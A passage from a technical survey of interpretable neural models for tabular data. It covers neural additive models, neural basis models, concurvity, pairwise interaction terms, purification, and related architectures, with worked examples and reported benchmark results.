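1. Switch the network to prediction mode, which turns off dropout and makes batch normalisation use its stored averages.
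2. Take the part of the network that ends with the embeddings and compute its Jacobian by automatic differentiation for several different patients.
3. Check that every entry outside the features' own blocks is exactly zero.
4. Check that every feature has a non-zero entry inside its own block for at least one patient.

Even a tiny non-zero value in step 3 is a failure, because multiplying by a mask's zeros gives exact zeros. In the layer normalisation example, the derivative of the first normalised age unit with respect to the first blood pressure unit is about −0.35. Step 4 finds features that have lost all their units through rounding, or all their information through block normalisation. An inactive ReLU can also make a block zero for one patient, which is one reason to test several patients.

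It's best to run the test before training, when a leak is easy to fix, and again whenever the architecture changes. Random starting weights are enough to reveal most leaks.

The Jacobian can miss a leak that passes through a step function or through a connection where the programmer has blocked the gradient, like those between Afchar and Hennequin's experts. Changing one feature by a large amount and comparing the other embeddings before and after catches these leaks. For a dense layer, this comparison should be exact if the batch size and hardware stay the same.

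## Adding the embeddings: generalised and neural additive models

Once every feature has its own embedding, the simplest way to make a prediction is to put a single linear layer on top. The result is always a GAM. If $z_j(x_j)$ is the embedding of feature $j$ and $w_j$ holds the weights that the last layer gives to its components, the model is

$$g(\mathbb{E}[y])=\beta+\sum_{j=1}^{d} w_j\cdot z_j(x_j),$$

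so the shape function of feature $j$ is $f_j(x_j)=w_j\cdot z_j(x_j)$.

A model of the risk of death might give the components of the temperature embedding $(\mathrm{ReLU}(37-t),\mathrm{ReLU}(t-37))$ weights of 0.3 and 0.5. The shape function is then a lopsided V, with values of 0.6 at 35 °C, 0 at 37 °C and 1.5 at 40 °C. If an age of 67 has the embedding $(1,1,0.35)$ and the weights for age are $(0.1,0.4,1)$, age contributes 0.85. With $\beta=-3$, a 67-year-old with a temperature of 40 °C has log-odds of $-3+1.5+0.85=-0.65$, which is a risk of about 34%.

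Single components of a learned embedding usually have no meaning of their own, because the embedding's coordinates can be changed without changing $f_j$. A plot of $f_j$ therefore makes sense even when a plot of one component would not.

### A neural additive model as a masked network

A NAM gives each feature a small network with one output and adds up the outputs. The last hidden layer of each small network is an embedding, and the output weights are $w_j$. A NAM drawn as one masked network has block-diagonal masks up to that layer, followed by a single column of ones.

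The path-count matrix of the whole network can't show that a model is additive, because all its entries are positive, as they would be for an ordinary network with one output. The model is a GAM if everything from the point where the features are first combined is linear, apart from the fixed link function. A single ReLU after that point can introduce interactions such as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$. The 2024 version of MENN is not a GAM because it passes its embeddings to a four-layer ordinary network. Replacing that network with one linear layer would make MENN a GAM.

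The two designs also differ in size and training. In the usual NAM, each feature network has hidden layers of 64, 64 and 32 units and 6,401 parameters, however many features there are. The 2024 MENN divides 150 units per hidden layer between the features, so each feature gets about nine in a table with 17 columns. Training a NAM adjusts and penalises the curves $f_j$ directly, while MENN trains its embeddings to be useful to a later network that mixes them.

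A NAM with one output reduces each feature's embedding to a single number, the weighted sum. For NAMs with several outputs, Agarwal and colleagues give each feature several small networks and let each task weight them differently. The outputs of these networks are in effect an embedding that all the tasks share, and the curve for task $t$ is $w_j^{(t)}\cdot z_j(x_j)$.

They tested this on six artificial tasks that shared two curves and differed in the third. With 2,500 training examples, separate NAMs had an average squared error of 1.083 and the shared version 0.712. About 0.69 of each error was noise that no model could predict. The benefit was much smaller on real data. When they treated predicting re-arrest for men and for women as two tasks, sharing raised the AUC (a score for ranking cases, where 1 is perfect) only from 0.737 to 0.739. The curves were more informative, showing that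 the severity of the charge mattered almost twice as much for women as for men.

### Fitting jumps

Agarwal and colleagues describe a 1999 forerunner of the NAM, an additive network that typically had one hidden unit per feature. A person had to inspect plots of the remaining errors, decide where to add or remove a unit, and retrain the network.

Modern feature networks have many units but can still learn curves that are too smooth. Real shape functions sometimes jump, for instance at a threshold where doctors start a treatment. To test whether a network could fit such jumps, Agarwal and colleagues took 100 evenly spaced points between −1 and 1, gave each a random probability, and drew 100 yes-or-no labels for each. A network with 1,024 ReLU units learned a fairly smooth curve even after 10,000 passes through the data.

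Their remedy was the exp-centred unit, or ExU. An ordinary unit computes $\mathrm{act}(wx+b)$, and an ExU computes

$$h(x)=\mathrm{act}\big(e^{w}(x-b)\big).$$

With $w=4$, the slope is about 55, and raising $w$ to 5 increases it to 148, so a small change in the stored weight can make the curve much steeper. The activation is a ReLU capped at 1, so with $w=4$ the unit rises from 0 to 1 over less than 1% of the range from −1 to 1 and is flat everywhere else. The network learns jumps poorly unless the weights start large, at around 3 or 4.

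ExUs fitted the random points much better, but this was a test of overfitting. The problem with ReLU also disappeared when each training step used the whole dataset instead of a small batch. When Agarwal and colleagues tuned NAMs on five real datasets, they chose ExUs for two and ordinary ReLU units for three. *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (Zhang, Martinelli and John, 2025) cites later work in which ReLU seemed to do better in practice. An ExU is best seen as an option for data with known thresholds.

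### Regularisation and ensembles

A network that can jump anywhere will also jump at noise. The NAM loss therefore includes a penalty on the size of the curves:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\ell(y,\hat y)+\frac{\lambda_1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d}f_j(x_j)^2\Big]+\lambda_2\gamma.$$

Here $\ell$ is the prediction loss and $\gamma$ measures the size of the weights. The output penalty, with strength $\lambda_1$, keeps a feature's contribution near zero unless the data support a larger one. Training also uses dropout inside each feature network and feature dropout, which removes whole feature networks at random. This tends to spread an effect over all the correlated features that could explain it. Tuning switched feature dropout off on four of the five datasets.

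Agarwal and colleagues then average 20 NAMs trained on different splits of the data. The average of several GAMs is another GAM, whose curve for age is the average of their age curves, so averaging doesn't make the model harder to read, as it usually would. Plotting the separate curves faintly behind the average shows where they disagree, which is often where there are few patients.

### The results in 2021

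The closest competitor was the EBM, which builds each shape function from shallow decision trees. Training cycles through the features. At each turn, it fits a small tree to the remaining error using one feature alone and adds it to the model. All the trees for age add up to a single step function of age, so an EBM without pairwise terms has the same form as a NAM. Agarwal and colleagues compared the two with simpler models and with unrestricted ones:

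| Model | Deaths in intensive care, AUC | Card fraud, AUC | California house prices, error | Credit scores, error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear or logistic regression | 0.791 | 0.975 | 0.728 | 4.344 |
| Single decision tree | 0.768 | 0.956 | 0.720 | 4.900 |
| NAM | 0.830 | 0.980 | 0.562 | 3.490 |
| EBM | 0.835 | 0.976 | 0.557 | 3.512 |
| XGBoost | 0.844 | 0.981 | 0.532 | 3.345 |
| Unrestricted network | 0.832 | 0.978 | 0.492 | 3.324 |

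NAMs and EBMs were about equally accurate. On credit scores, replacing straight lines with curves achieved 84% of the unrestricted network's improvement over linear regression. On house prices, it achieved 70%. House prices are hard for a GAM to predict because they depend on location. The longitude curve jumps near San Francisco and Los Angeles, but it has to add the same amount to every district at the same longitude, however far north or south.

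The readable intensive-care curves revealed a problem with missing data. The risk curve for PFratio, which measures how well oxygen passes from the lungs into the blood, dropped sharply at 332. Most patients had no measurement, often because they seemed well and doctors had skipped the test, and someone had filled the gaps with the average, 332. The risk also fell when bilirubin, a sign of liver trouble, rose above 50, probably because such patients receive intensive treatment.

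The bilirubin curve describes exactly how the model makes its predictions, but it would be a bad guide to treatment, because raising a patient's bilirubin to 51 would not make them safer. Agarwal and colleagues state that NAMs are not causal models.

### Sharing one embedding function: neural basis models

A NAM for hundreds of features needs hundreds of small networks. The neural basis model (NBM) of Radenovic and colleagues uses one network for all of them. It takes in a single number and returns 100, which they call basis functions, and each feature combines these with its own weights:

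$$f_j(x_j)=\sum_{k=1}^{100}a_{jk}\,h_k(x_j).$$

This is the formula $w_j\cdot z_j(x_j)$ with the same embedding function for every feature. If an age and a blood pressure both become 0.3 after scaling, they get the same embedding, and only the weights $a_{jk}$ distinguish them. The age curve still depends on age alone.

The shared network has 62,820 parameters, and each feature adds about 100 more, compared with about 6,400 per feature in a NAM. The two models are the same size at about ten features. With 278 features, a model with one output needs about 1.8 million parameters as a NAM and 91,000 as an NBM. NBMs made predictions five to seven times faster than the grouped version of the NAM. On the text dataset where the grouped NAM processed 23 examples per second, the NBM processed 9,000. Nearly all the features are zero in any one document, so the NBM can compute the embedding of zero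 once and reuse it for all the absent words.

Sharing did not reduce accuracy. The NBM's error on California house prices was 0.564, compared with 0.572 for the NAM and 0.559 for the EBM. The NBM also beat the NAM on all eight other datasets, usually by very little. Unrestricted models were sometimes much more accurate. On a dataset of forest types, all three additive models classified about 74% of examples correctly, compared with 97% for an ordinary network. XGBoost's error on house prices was 0.443, much lower than in the 2021 comparison, though that comparison used a different split of the data.

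*Neural Additive and Basis Models with Feature Selection and Interactions* tested its feature-selecting versions on two datasets, with 4,296 and 5,000 features. With 500 networks, these versions were the most accurate of the GAMs tested, but with 50 networks they did worse than other GAMs.

### Prototypes and layers of curves

Xiong, Sinha and Zhang (2024), in *ProtoNAM*, tried to give neural networks the sharp local detail of trees. Their model learns a set of typical values, or prototypes, $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_t$ for each feature, and a straight line $a_kx+b_k$ for each prototype. It then averages the lines, giving more weight to nearby prototypes:

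$$A(x)=\frac{\sum_k(a_kx+b_k)\,\rho_k}{\sum_k\rho_k},\qquad \rho_k=\exp\!\Big(-\frac{(x-\mu_k)^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big).$$

During training, $\sigma$ shrinks from 1 towards 0. Early on, every prototype affects every value, but by the end each value uses only the line of its nearest prototype. If there are age prototypes at 60 and 80, a 67-year-old patient then gets the line for 60 and a 73-year-old the line for 80, so the curve can jump at 70. A piecewise-linear encoding can bend at a bin edge but can't jump there.

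The result $A(x)$ goes into a feature network with up to four layers. Each layer produces an embedding, a small predictor turns that embedding into a number, and the shape function is the sum of these numbers. The network is trained to predict well from the first layer alone, then from the first two together, and so on, so later layers learn to correct earlier ones. Boosted trees work in a similar way. For longitude in the California data, the first layer learned the broad trend and the peak near Los Angeles, and the second added the jump near San Francisco.

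ProtoNAM had the best average rank of the seven additive models tested, but its margins were small. Its error on house prices was 0.553, compared with 0.558 for NODE-GAM, a tree-like neural GAM, and 0.559 for the EBM. On the other three datasets it tied with the best competitor or came within 0.001 of it. The layered training accounted for most of the gain over the NAM's error of 0.572 on house prices. Removing it raised ProtoNAM's error to 0.568, while removing the prototypes raised it only to 0.555.

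The prototypes had more effect on the curves. ProtoNAM's curve shows a sudden dip in prices at 117.7° W, which Xiong and colleagues traced to Laguna Woods Village, a large retirement community. They present this as a more accurate explanation, but the model applies the same dip to every district at that longitude, so the sharper curve doesn't correctly explain why homes in Laguna Woods are cheaper.

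They also used several outputs to avoid treating gender as a predictor of income. The model omits gender as a feature and learns separate output weights for men and women, with no loss of accuracy. They describe this as fairer, but a person's gender still determines which weights the model uses, so two people who differ only in gender can get different predictions.

### Additive models against current tabular models

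Recent comparisons are less favourable to NAMs than the 2021 results. *Beyond Black-Box Predictions* (2025) tuned all its models and found that NAMs were only marginally better than classical GAMs, and worse on some datasets, while EBMs performed strongly. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) compared strictly additive models with XGBoost on 24 datasets. XGBoost beat the GAM on 12 of 14 regression tasks but only 5 of 10 classification tasks, so separate curves may be enough for many yes-or-no questions.

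Neural networks without the additive restriction have caught up with boosted trees. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,053 datasets and kept 51 that represent realistic prediction tasks. The best neural networks matched or outperformed boosted trees once the models were tuned and several versions of each were averaged.

*TabPFN-2.5* (2025) describes a pretrained foundation model that takes a new table's training rows as input and predicts the missing answers in one pass. The model outperformed many tuned models, including boosted trees, on a smaller version of the same benchmark, for tables with up to 10,000 rows and 500 features.

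Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) report a more favourable result in *Rethinking GA2Ms*. Their spline model ranked in the top third of about 30 models on 300 datasets, but it includes pairwise terms, and they report that a version without them did worse. They also removed whole regions from the training data of 40 regression tasks and tested the models on those regions. The spline model lost less accuracy than LightGBM, a boosted-tree system. Additive structure could explain this, but so could the fact that splines are smoother than trees, and the comparison doesn't separate the two.

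An accuracy gap may be worth accepting if the curves explain the data. Whether they do depends largely on how the features are related.

### Two features with the same information

Suppose $x_2=x_1$ for every patient, perhaps because a table records the same measurement twice, and the outcome is $2x_1$. For any number $c$, the curves

$$f_1(x_1)=c\,x_1,\qquad f_2(x_2)=(2-c)\,x_2$$

predict every outcome perfectly. With $c=1$, the features matter equally. With $c=2$, only the first one matters. With $c=100$, the first has an enormous positive effect and the second an enormous negative one. The curves needn't even be straight, because adding any function $h(x_1)$ to the first and subtracting $h(x_2)$ from the second changes nothing.

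Centring doesn't help, because it fixes only the height of each curve. Masks don't separate the features' effects in the data either. They guarantee only that the network computes $f_1$ from $x_1$ alone, which is still true when $c=100$.

The general name for this problem is concurvity. Siems, Ripken and colleagues (2023), in *Curve Your Enthusiasm*, define perfect concurvity as the existence of functions $g_1,\dots,g_d$, which we can take not to be all constant, such that

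$$c_0+\sum_{j=1}^{d}g_j(x_j)=0$$

for every row of the data. Anyone could add these functions to the fitted curves without changing a single prediction on that data. In practice the sum is usually only close to zero, and then very different curves give almost the same predictions.

Checking the correlations between features can miss concurvity. If $x_1$ follows a standard normal distribution and $x_2=|x_1|$, their correlation is zero, because large values of $x_2$ are equally likely to come from negative and positive values of $x_1$. But a GAM can learn $f_1(x_1)=|x_1|$, which duplicates $x_2$. When Siems and colleagues trained a NAM on such data, the fitted curves had a correlation of 0.92.

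This affects a common argument for additive models. Agarwal and colleagues found that race affected the predictions of a re-arrest model, and suggested keeping race during training and then setting its curve to zero. They reason that leaving race out would push its effect onto correlated features. That is a real risk, but keeping race in doesn't guarantee that its curve captures the whole effect. In the example with two identical features, deleting $f_2$ removes the whole effect if $c=0$, half of it if $c=1$, and none of it if $c=2$.

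### Penalties against concurvity

Siems and colleagues add a penalty to the loss, equal to the average absolute correlation between pairs of fitted curves:

$$R_\perp=\frac{2}{d(d-1)}\sum_{i<j}\big|\mathrm{Corr}\big(f_i(x_i),f_j(x_j)\big)\big|.$$

Curves that are all uncorrelated with one another can't cancel out, because the variance of their sum is the sum of their variances. If the sum is constant, every variance must be zero, so every curve must be flat.

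But this doesn't make the answer unique. Return to $x_2=x_1$ and the outcome $2x_1$, write $x$ for the common value, and split the outcome into $x+r(x)$ and $x-r(x)$. The covariance of the two parts is $\mathrm{Var}(x)-\mathrm{Var}(r(x))$, so they are uncorrelated for every function $r$ with the same variance as $x$. Choosing $r(x)=x$ gives all the credit to the first feature, and $r(x)=-x$ gives it all to the second. If $x$ is spread evenly between −1 and 1, $r(x)=2|x|-1$ also works and gives two kinked curves that add up to a straight line. All of these predict perfectly with a penalty of zero. (When one curve is flat, its correlation is undefined, and we count it as zero.)

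In experiments with two identical features, a NAM without the penalty used both, while a NAM with the penalty tended to rely on one or the other, with neither feature favoured. When the features had a correlation of 0.9 and only $x_1$ affected the outcome, the penalised NAM was more likely to rely on $x_1$. The penalty can therefore help when the data contain even weak evidence about which feature matters.

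On the California data, the penalty reduced the average correlation between curves from about 0.2 to 0.05. The curves for population and number of households, which largely cancelled each other without the penalty, were close to flat with it. Test error rose from about 0.58 to 0.64. Siems and colleagues consider this a modest loss, but it is nearly as large as the gap between the NAM and the unrestricted network in 2021. On Adult, a dataset for predicting income, the curves were almost uncorrelated even without the penalty.

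A harder artificial example has seven related features, of which only $x_1$, $x_5$ and $x_6$ directly affect the outcome. An ordinary NAM ranked $x_4$ and $x_2$ above $x_5$. With the penalty, the NAM ranked the three correct features highest, but the share of variance explained fell from 80.8% to 79.3%.

Zhang and colleagues use the same example to argue that no method can reliably find the right features from accuracy alone. Since $x_5$ is roughly $x_3^2$, a model can use $x_3$ in its place. NAMs trained on the correct three features had an error of 0.528, compared with 0.539 when $x_3$ replaced $x_5$, and the standard deviation between runs was about 0.01. They also show that curves with low correlation can still depend on each other nonlinearly, as the kinked curves do, and suggest penalties that detect such dependence.

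It's less clear that neural networks make concurvity worse. Zhang and colleagues say that the networks' greater flexibility does make it worse, but Siems and colleagues found about as much concurvity in a traditional spline GAM as in an unpenalised NAM of similar accuracy.

### What agreement between training runs can show

Training the same model many times from different starting weights shows how much its curves vary. Radenovic and colleagues did this 100 times on the California data, and the average standard deviation of the curves was 0.99 for NAMs and 0.20 for NBMs. The NAM curves diverged mostly where data were scarce, because each feature network had to fit those regions using only its own feature, while the NBM could use shapes it had learned from other features.

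Disagreement between runs is a clear sign that the data don't determine the curve. Agreement is weaker evidence that they do, because every run may share the same bias. For example, when two features are identical, the NAM's output penalty favours the split that minimises $c^2+(2-c)^2$, which is $c=1$. If training finds that minimum, every run will give the two features equal credit, even if the outcome depends on only one of them.

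The concurvity penalty penalises that split, because two identical curves have a correlation of 1. So with the same data and the same predictions, one reasonable penalty makes both features look equally important, while another can make only one look important. For longitude and latitude in the California data, Siems and colleagues found that the concurvity penalty made the importance scores cluster around two values over 60 runs. The scores varied less overall, but which feature looked important could still depend on the starting weights.

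Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend showing experts several models that predict about equally well and letting them use their knowledge of the subject to choose. This seems right when the aim is to learn about the world. One set of curves is enough when the aim is only to check what a deployed model does, because the curves describe that model exactly.

### Curves that average over an interaction

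Even when features are unrelated, a GAM's curves can be misleading if the features interact. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* gives an example from bicycle rentals. Rentals peak during the morning and evening commutes on working days, and around midday on days off. A model with a separate curve for each kind of day adds 246 rentals at 8 am on a working day and subtracts 122 at 8 am on a day off. A GAM has only one curve for the hour, so it must make the same adjustment at 8 am on both kinds of day.

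In the worst case, the effects cancel completely. One of the artificial datasets in the same paper has the outcome

$$y=x_1^2+\log|x_2|\,\sin\!\big(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_3\big),$$

with $x_3$ spread evenly between −1 and 1. The sine is positive as often as it is negative, so the effect of $x_2$ averages to zero. The GAM's curve for $x_2$ was nearly flat, and the model explained only 53% of the variance. Someone reading the plot would conclude that $x_2$ hardly matters, when in fact it has a large effect whose direction depends on $x_3$.

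## Letting features interact after they are embedded

### What an additive model cannot learn

Let $y=x_1x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent and have mean zero. The average outcome at each value of $x_1$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[y\mid x_1]=x_1\,\mathbb{E}[x_2]=0,$$

so a curve for $x_1$ alone has nothing to follow, and neither does a curve for $x_2$. Using both curves together doesn't help either, because

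$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,(f_1(x_1)+f_2(x_2))\big]=\mathbb{E}[x_1f_1(x_1)]\,\mathbb{E}[x_2]+\mathbb{E}[x_1]\,\mathbb{E}[x_2f_2(x_2)]=0.$$

The average squared error is therefore $\mathbb{E}[y^2]$ plus the average of $(f_1+f_2)^2$, and it is smallest when both curves are zero everywhere. The best additive model thus explains none of the outcome's variance, however much data it is trained on, even though the two features determine the outcome exactly.

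This depends on the means. Suppose both features are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and write $x_1=\tfrac12+u$ and $x_2=\tfrac12+v$. Then

$$x_1x_2=\tfrac14+\tfrac12u+\tfrac12v+uv.$$

Only the last term is an interaction. It accounts for 1/7 of the variance, so an additive model explains the other 6/7. Whether a model needs an interaction term also depends on the scale of the outcome. For positive features, $\log(x_1x_2)=\log x_1+\log x_2$, so a GAM with a logarithmic link function can represent the product exactly.

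### What mixing the embeddings costs

A nonlinear layer that receives both embeddings can learn the product. If the features take only the values −1 and 1, and the embeddings pass them on unchanged, then

$$x_1x_2=\tfrac12\big(|x_1+x_2|-|x_1-x_2|\big).$$

Each absolute value takes two ReLU units, so four units are enough.

All four depend on both features. The masks still guarantee that the embedding of $x_1$ depends on $x_1$ alone, but this separation ends at the layer that combines the embeddings. Raising $x_1$ from −1 to 1 raises the output by 2 when $x_2=1$ and lowers it by 2 when $x_2=-1$, so no single number describes the effect of $x_1$.

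Ordinary training can mix features even when the task doesn't require it. In *Neural Interaction Transparency*, Tsang, Liu and colleagues (2018) trained ten networks with four hidden layers of 100 units on the outcome $x_1x_2+x_3x_4$, then looked for units with non-zero paths from all four features. With the usual penalties on large weights, the first hidden layer mostly kept the two products separate. In the second, nearly every unit that captured either product depended on all four features.

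Several designs allow some mixing but restrict it, so that a reader can still say something definite about each feature.

### Adding chosen pairs

The most cautious option is to add terms for a few pairs:

$$g(\mathbb{E}[y])=\beta+\sum_j f_j(x_j)+\sum_{(i,j)\in S}f_{ij}(x_i,x_j).$$

Lou, Caruana and colleagues (2013) introduced the GA2M model in *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions*. In a masked network, each of its pairwise terms would be a block of hidden units that receives the embeddings of two features and feeds only the final sum.

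The difficulty is choosing the set of pairs $S$. Lou and colleagues first fit the single-feature curves and keep the residuals, the errors that remain. Their ranking method, FAST, then tests each pair with a crude model that cuts the range of each feature once, dividing the plane into four quadrants, and predicts the average residual in each quadrant. FAST tries every combination of cuts and scores the pair by the lowest squared error.

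In the earlier example of $x_1x_2$, with both features spread evenly between −1 and 1, the single-feature curves are flat, so the residual is the outcome itself. The best cuts are at zero, and the quadrant averages are ¼ and −¼ in a checkerboard pattern. These four averages explain 56% of the variance, so the pair ranks high. The program then fits a full two-feature function to each of the top pairs, leaving the single-feature curves fixed.

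On an artificial function with 11 true pairs and 10,000 examples, FAST ranked ten of them at the top. The run took about 10 seconds, whereas the most accurate competing method took almost a week. The search is harder with 100 features, which form 4,950 pairs, and Lou and colleagues needed about a million examples to rank them reasonably well. Correlation can also produce false pairs. When $x_6$ had no effect but was closely correlated with $x_1$, FAST could select $(x_2,x_6)$ because $x_1$ and $x_2$ interact. The false term's weight shrank once the model fitted all the selected pairs together.

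EBMs follow the same procedure. *Knowledge-Guided Machine Learning* (2025), which uses them to find storm clouds in satellite images, notes that the model includes terms with three or more features only if the user adds them by hand. The documentation of InterpretML, the software library that provides EBMs, gives a default of three pairs per feature for classification and five for regression. With 20 features, that is 60 or 100 heat maps. Lou and colleagues allowed up to 1,000 pairs in their accuracy tests, far more than anyone would read.

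One curve no longer describes age's whole contribution, so a reader also needs the heat map for every pair that includes age. Even then, an expert may find the plots hard to justify, as *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (2026) points out about EBMs with pairs chosen by FAST.

### When main effects and interactions trade places

Pair terms also create a new ambiguity. Any function of $x_1$ can move from $f_1$ into $f_{12}$ without changing a prediction, because $f_{12}$ may depend on $x_1$ in any way it likes. For example,

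$$x_1+x_2+x_1x_2=(x_1+1)(x_2+1)-1.$$

The left side looks like two main effects (effects of one feature alone) plus an interaction, while the right side looks like only an interaction. This problem arises even when the features are independent, unlike concurvity, which requires related features.

Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, fix the split between single-feature terms and interactions by requiring that an interaction contain only what the single-feature terms cannot express. This means that every row and column in a table of pair effects must average zero over the data. Their algorithm moves any non-zero row average into the curve of the row's feature, does the same for the columns, and repeats until all the averages are zero.

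Suppose a model adds 1 to the risk score of patients who are both old and have high blood pressure, and 0 for everyone else. It stores all of this in the pair table, with rows for younger and older patients and columns for normal and high blood pressure. If all four combinations are equally common, the table changes as follows:

$$\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}\;\to\;\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\-0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix}\;\to\;\begin{pmatrix}0.25&-0.25\\-0.25&0.25\end{pmatrix}.$$

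The first step moves the row averages, 0 and 0.5, into the age curve. The second step moves the column averages, −0.25 and 0.25, into the blood pressure curve. Centring the age curve then moves 0.25 into the constant. Each feature now contributes −0.25 or 0.25 on its own, and all four predictions are unchanged.

If the model instead added 1 for patients who were old *or* had high blood pressure, purification would give the same two curves and the same pair table with its signs reversed. The purified forms of "and" and "or" differ only in those signs and the constant.

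The purified split is unique unless the features are perfectly dependent, but it changes with the population. If only 10% of patients have high blood pressure, whatever their age, the gap between older and younger patients in the age curve falls from 0.5 to 0.1, although the model is the same. Anyone reporting a purified curve therefore needs to state which data it averages over.

How much purification changes a model depends on how the model was trained. It greatly changed boosted trees with two splits, whose training doesn't favor main effects. On the COMPAS data, many of their main effects had the opposite sign from those in a GAM before purification, but agreed with them afterward. On the California data, the raw longitude-latitude term assigned the highest home prices to locations in the Pacific Ocean. GA2M fits its single-feature curves first, and in its model of deaths in intensive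 care, the age curve hardly changed. The curve for blood urea nitrogen, a kidney test that took part in many interactions, still changed noticeably.

InterpretML now includes a purification function. The function works on tables, so a neural network's pair terms would first need to be approximated by step functions. It also can't resolve concurvity, because it only rearranges the terms of a fitted model.

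### Learning which features may meet

FAST chooses pairs of features before the model learns a function for each pair. Neural Interaction Transparency (NIT), by Tsang and colleagues, learns groups of interacting features by gradient descent, and a group can contain more than two features. The network has 20 separate blocks whose outputs add up to the prediction. Each block starts with access to all the features and has one gate per feature, which training pushes towards 0 or 1. The sum of block $i$'s gates, $\hat k_i$, estimates how many features the block uses.

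The designer sets a maximum group size $K$, and training adds this penalty to the loss:

$$\max\big(\max_i\hat k_i-K,\;0\big)+\lambda\cdot\big(\text{average }\hat k_i\text{ over the blocks in use}\big).$$

If three blocks use 2, 4 and 1 features and $K=2$, the first part is 2, because the largest block is two features over the limit. The second part is $7\lambda/3$, which favours small groups even below the limit.

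Once the groups meet the limit and stop changing, the program freezes the gates and trains the network again from new starting weights. The frozen gates are a weight mask, so a block whose gate for age is closed can no longer depend on age, for the same reason as in MADE or MENN.

NIT separated $x_1x_2$ from $x_3x_4$ completely. On real data, larger groups helped in some cases:

| Model | California house prices, error | Bicycle rentals, error |
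|---|---|---|
| GAM | 0.506 | 0.55 |
| GA2M | 0.435 | 0.307 |
| NIT, up to 2 features | 0.448 | 0.31 |
| NIT, up to 3 features | 0.437 | 0.26 |
| NIT, up to 4 features | 0.43 | 0.240 |
| Unrestricted network | 0.445 | 0.22 |

Pairs of features were nearly enough for house prices. For bicycle rentals, groups of four recovered much of what pairs missed, but nobody can plot a function of four features. A reader can still list the features that may interact with age in that model and rule out the rest.

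Training is not guaranteed to find the right groups. Tsang and colleagues also tried a version without fixed blocks, in which every weight has its own gate. To count the features that reach each unit in the last hidden layer, they multiplied the gate matrices and squashed every large entry to about 1. The result resembles the path-count matrix but is trainable. This version had errors of 0.43 for house prices and 0.26 for bicycle rentals.

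### Curves alongside a transformer

NAMformer, the model that *Beyond Black-Box Predictions* proposes, places no limit on interactions. Each feature gets its own embedding $z_j$, and a transformer mixes all of them. Small one-layer networks also read the embeddings before the transformer does, and the prediction adds everything up:

$$g(\mathbb{E}[y])=\beta+\sum_jf_j(z_j(x_j))+G(z_1,\dots,z_d).$$

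Here $G$ is the transformer's contribution. It could account for the whole prediction and leave the curves $f_j$ meaningless, which is a larger version of the ambiguity in pair terms. To prevent this, training uses feature dropout, as NAMs do, and sometimes drops $G$ too. When $f_k$ is the only term left, the prediction that minimizes squared error is $\mathbb{E}[y\mid x_k]$, the average outcome at each value of $x_k$.

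The paper proves that the error of $f_k$ is at most twice the overall training loss. But the proof assumes that the loss is spread evenly over the patterns of removed terms, and one feature alone will usually predict much worse than the whole model. Training also rarely leaves a curve on its own. The simulations used a 10% chance of removal. If the removals are independent, a given curve is alone in about one in 1,100 draws with three features and one in 110 million with eight. The curves must therefore learn mostly alongside other terms.

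The masked networks learned curves that matched the true ones fairly well in simulations where the outcome was a sum of curves plus the product of all the features. With four features, their average $R^2$ was 0.92 (1 is perfect), compared with 0.65 for a NAM and 0.53 for an EBM. With nine features, the scores were 0.76, 0.51 and 0.33.

On eight real datasets, NAMformer was about as accurate as the same transformer without the curves. After separate tuning, its squared error on California house prices was 0.173, compared with 0.184 for the plain transformer, 0.194 for an EBM with pairs and 0.159 for XGBoost.

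A NAMformer curve can be misleading about a feature's own effect. Suppose the outcome is $x_2$, and $x_1$ has no effect but has a correlation of 0.8 with $x_2$. If both features follow a standard normal distribution, the average outcome given $x_1$ is $0.8x_1$, so the ideal curve for $x_1$ is a steep line. If the features are instead independent and the outcome is $y=x_1x_2$, both ideal curves are flat and only the transformer captures the interaction. The curves describe averages over patients, and the transformer's term can move an individual patient's prediction far from the sum of the curves.

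### Correcting a linear coefficient for each example

Xu, Negri and Roth (2025), in *NIMO*, start from linear regression and let the other features adjust each coefficient:

$$f(x)=\beta_0+\sum_j\beta_jx_j\big(1+g_j(x_{-j})\big),\qquad g_j(0)=0.$$

Here $x_{-j}$ means all the features except $x_j$. Every feature is scaled to have mean zero and standard deviation one, so zero is the average value across patients. One shared network computes all the corrections $g_j$. For each $g_j$, it receives the patient's features with $x_j$ hidden by an input mask, along with a code that identifies $j$.

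If every other feature is at its average, all the other terms are multiplied by zero and the correction to $\beta_j$ is also zero. The model reduces to $\beta_0+\beta_jx_j$, so raising $x_j$ by one standard deviation changes the prediction by exactly $\beta_j$.

Away from the average, this can change a lot. The first test of Xu and colleagues used the outcome

$$y=3x_1\big(1+\tanh(10x_2)\big)-3x_2\big(1+\sin(-2x_1)\big)$$

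plus noise. The coefficient of $x_1$ is 3, and that is its slope when $x_2=0$. When $x_2=1$, the slope at $x_1=0$ is about 12. Half of that comes from the term that belongs to $x_2$, where $x_1$ appears in the correction. Reading $\beta_1$ together with its own correction would give 6, which is still only half the effect.

The design also excludes some simple functions. NIMO can't represent $x_1x_2$ exactly. In that function $x_1$ has no effect when $x_2$ is average, which forces $\beta_1=0$ and removes the correction too. The model can only approximate the product by combining a tiny coefficient with a huge correction. It can't represent $x_1^2$ either. Xu and colleagues suggest adding such terms as new features, but then nobody can change $x_1$ while holding $x_1^2$ at its average, so the coefficient loses its simple meaning.

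With 200 training examples, NIMO's squared error on the test above was 0.17, compared with 0.45 for an ordinary network and 19 for a sparse linear model. This test favours NIMO because the data came from a formula of the same form as the model. On a dataset of 442 diabetes patients, all the methods, including the linear one, had similar errors. On Boston house prices, NIMO clearly beat the linear model and matched the ordinary network.

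### Choosing between several curves

The GAM for bicycle rentals failed at 8 am because it had one curve for the hour, when working days and days off need different ones. Xiong, Sinha and Zhang (2026), in *Neural Additive Experts*, give each feature several curves, usually four, and let the other features choose between them. Feature $i$'s contribution is

$$o_i=\sum_kr_{ik}(x)\,o_{ik}(x_i),$$

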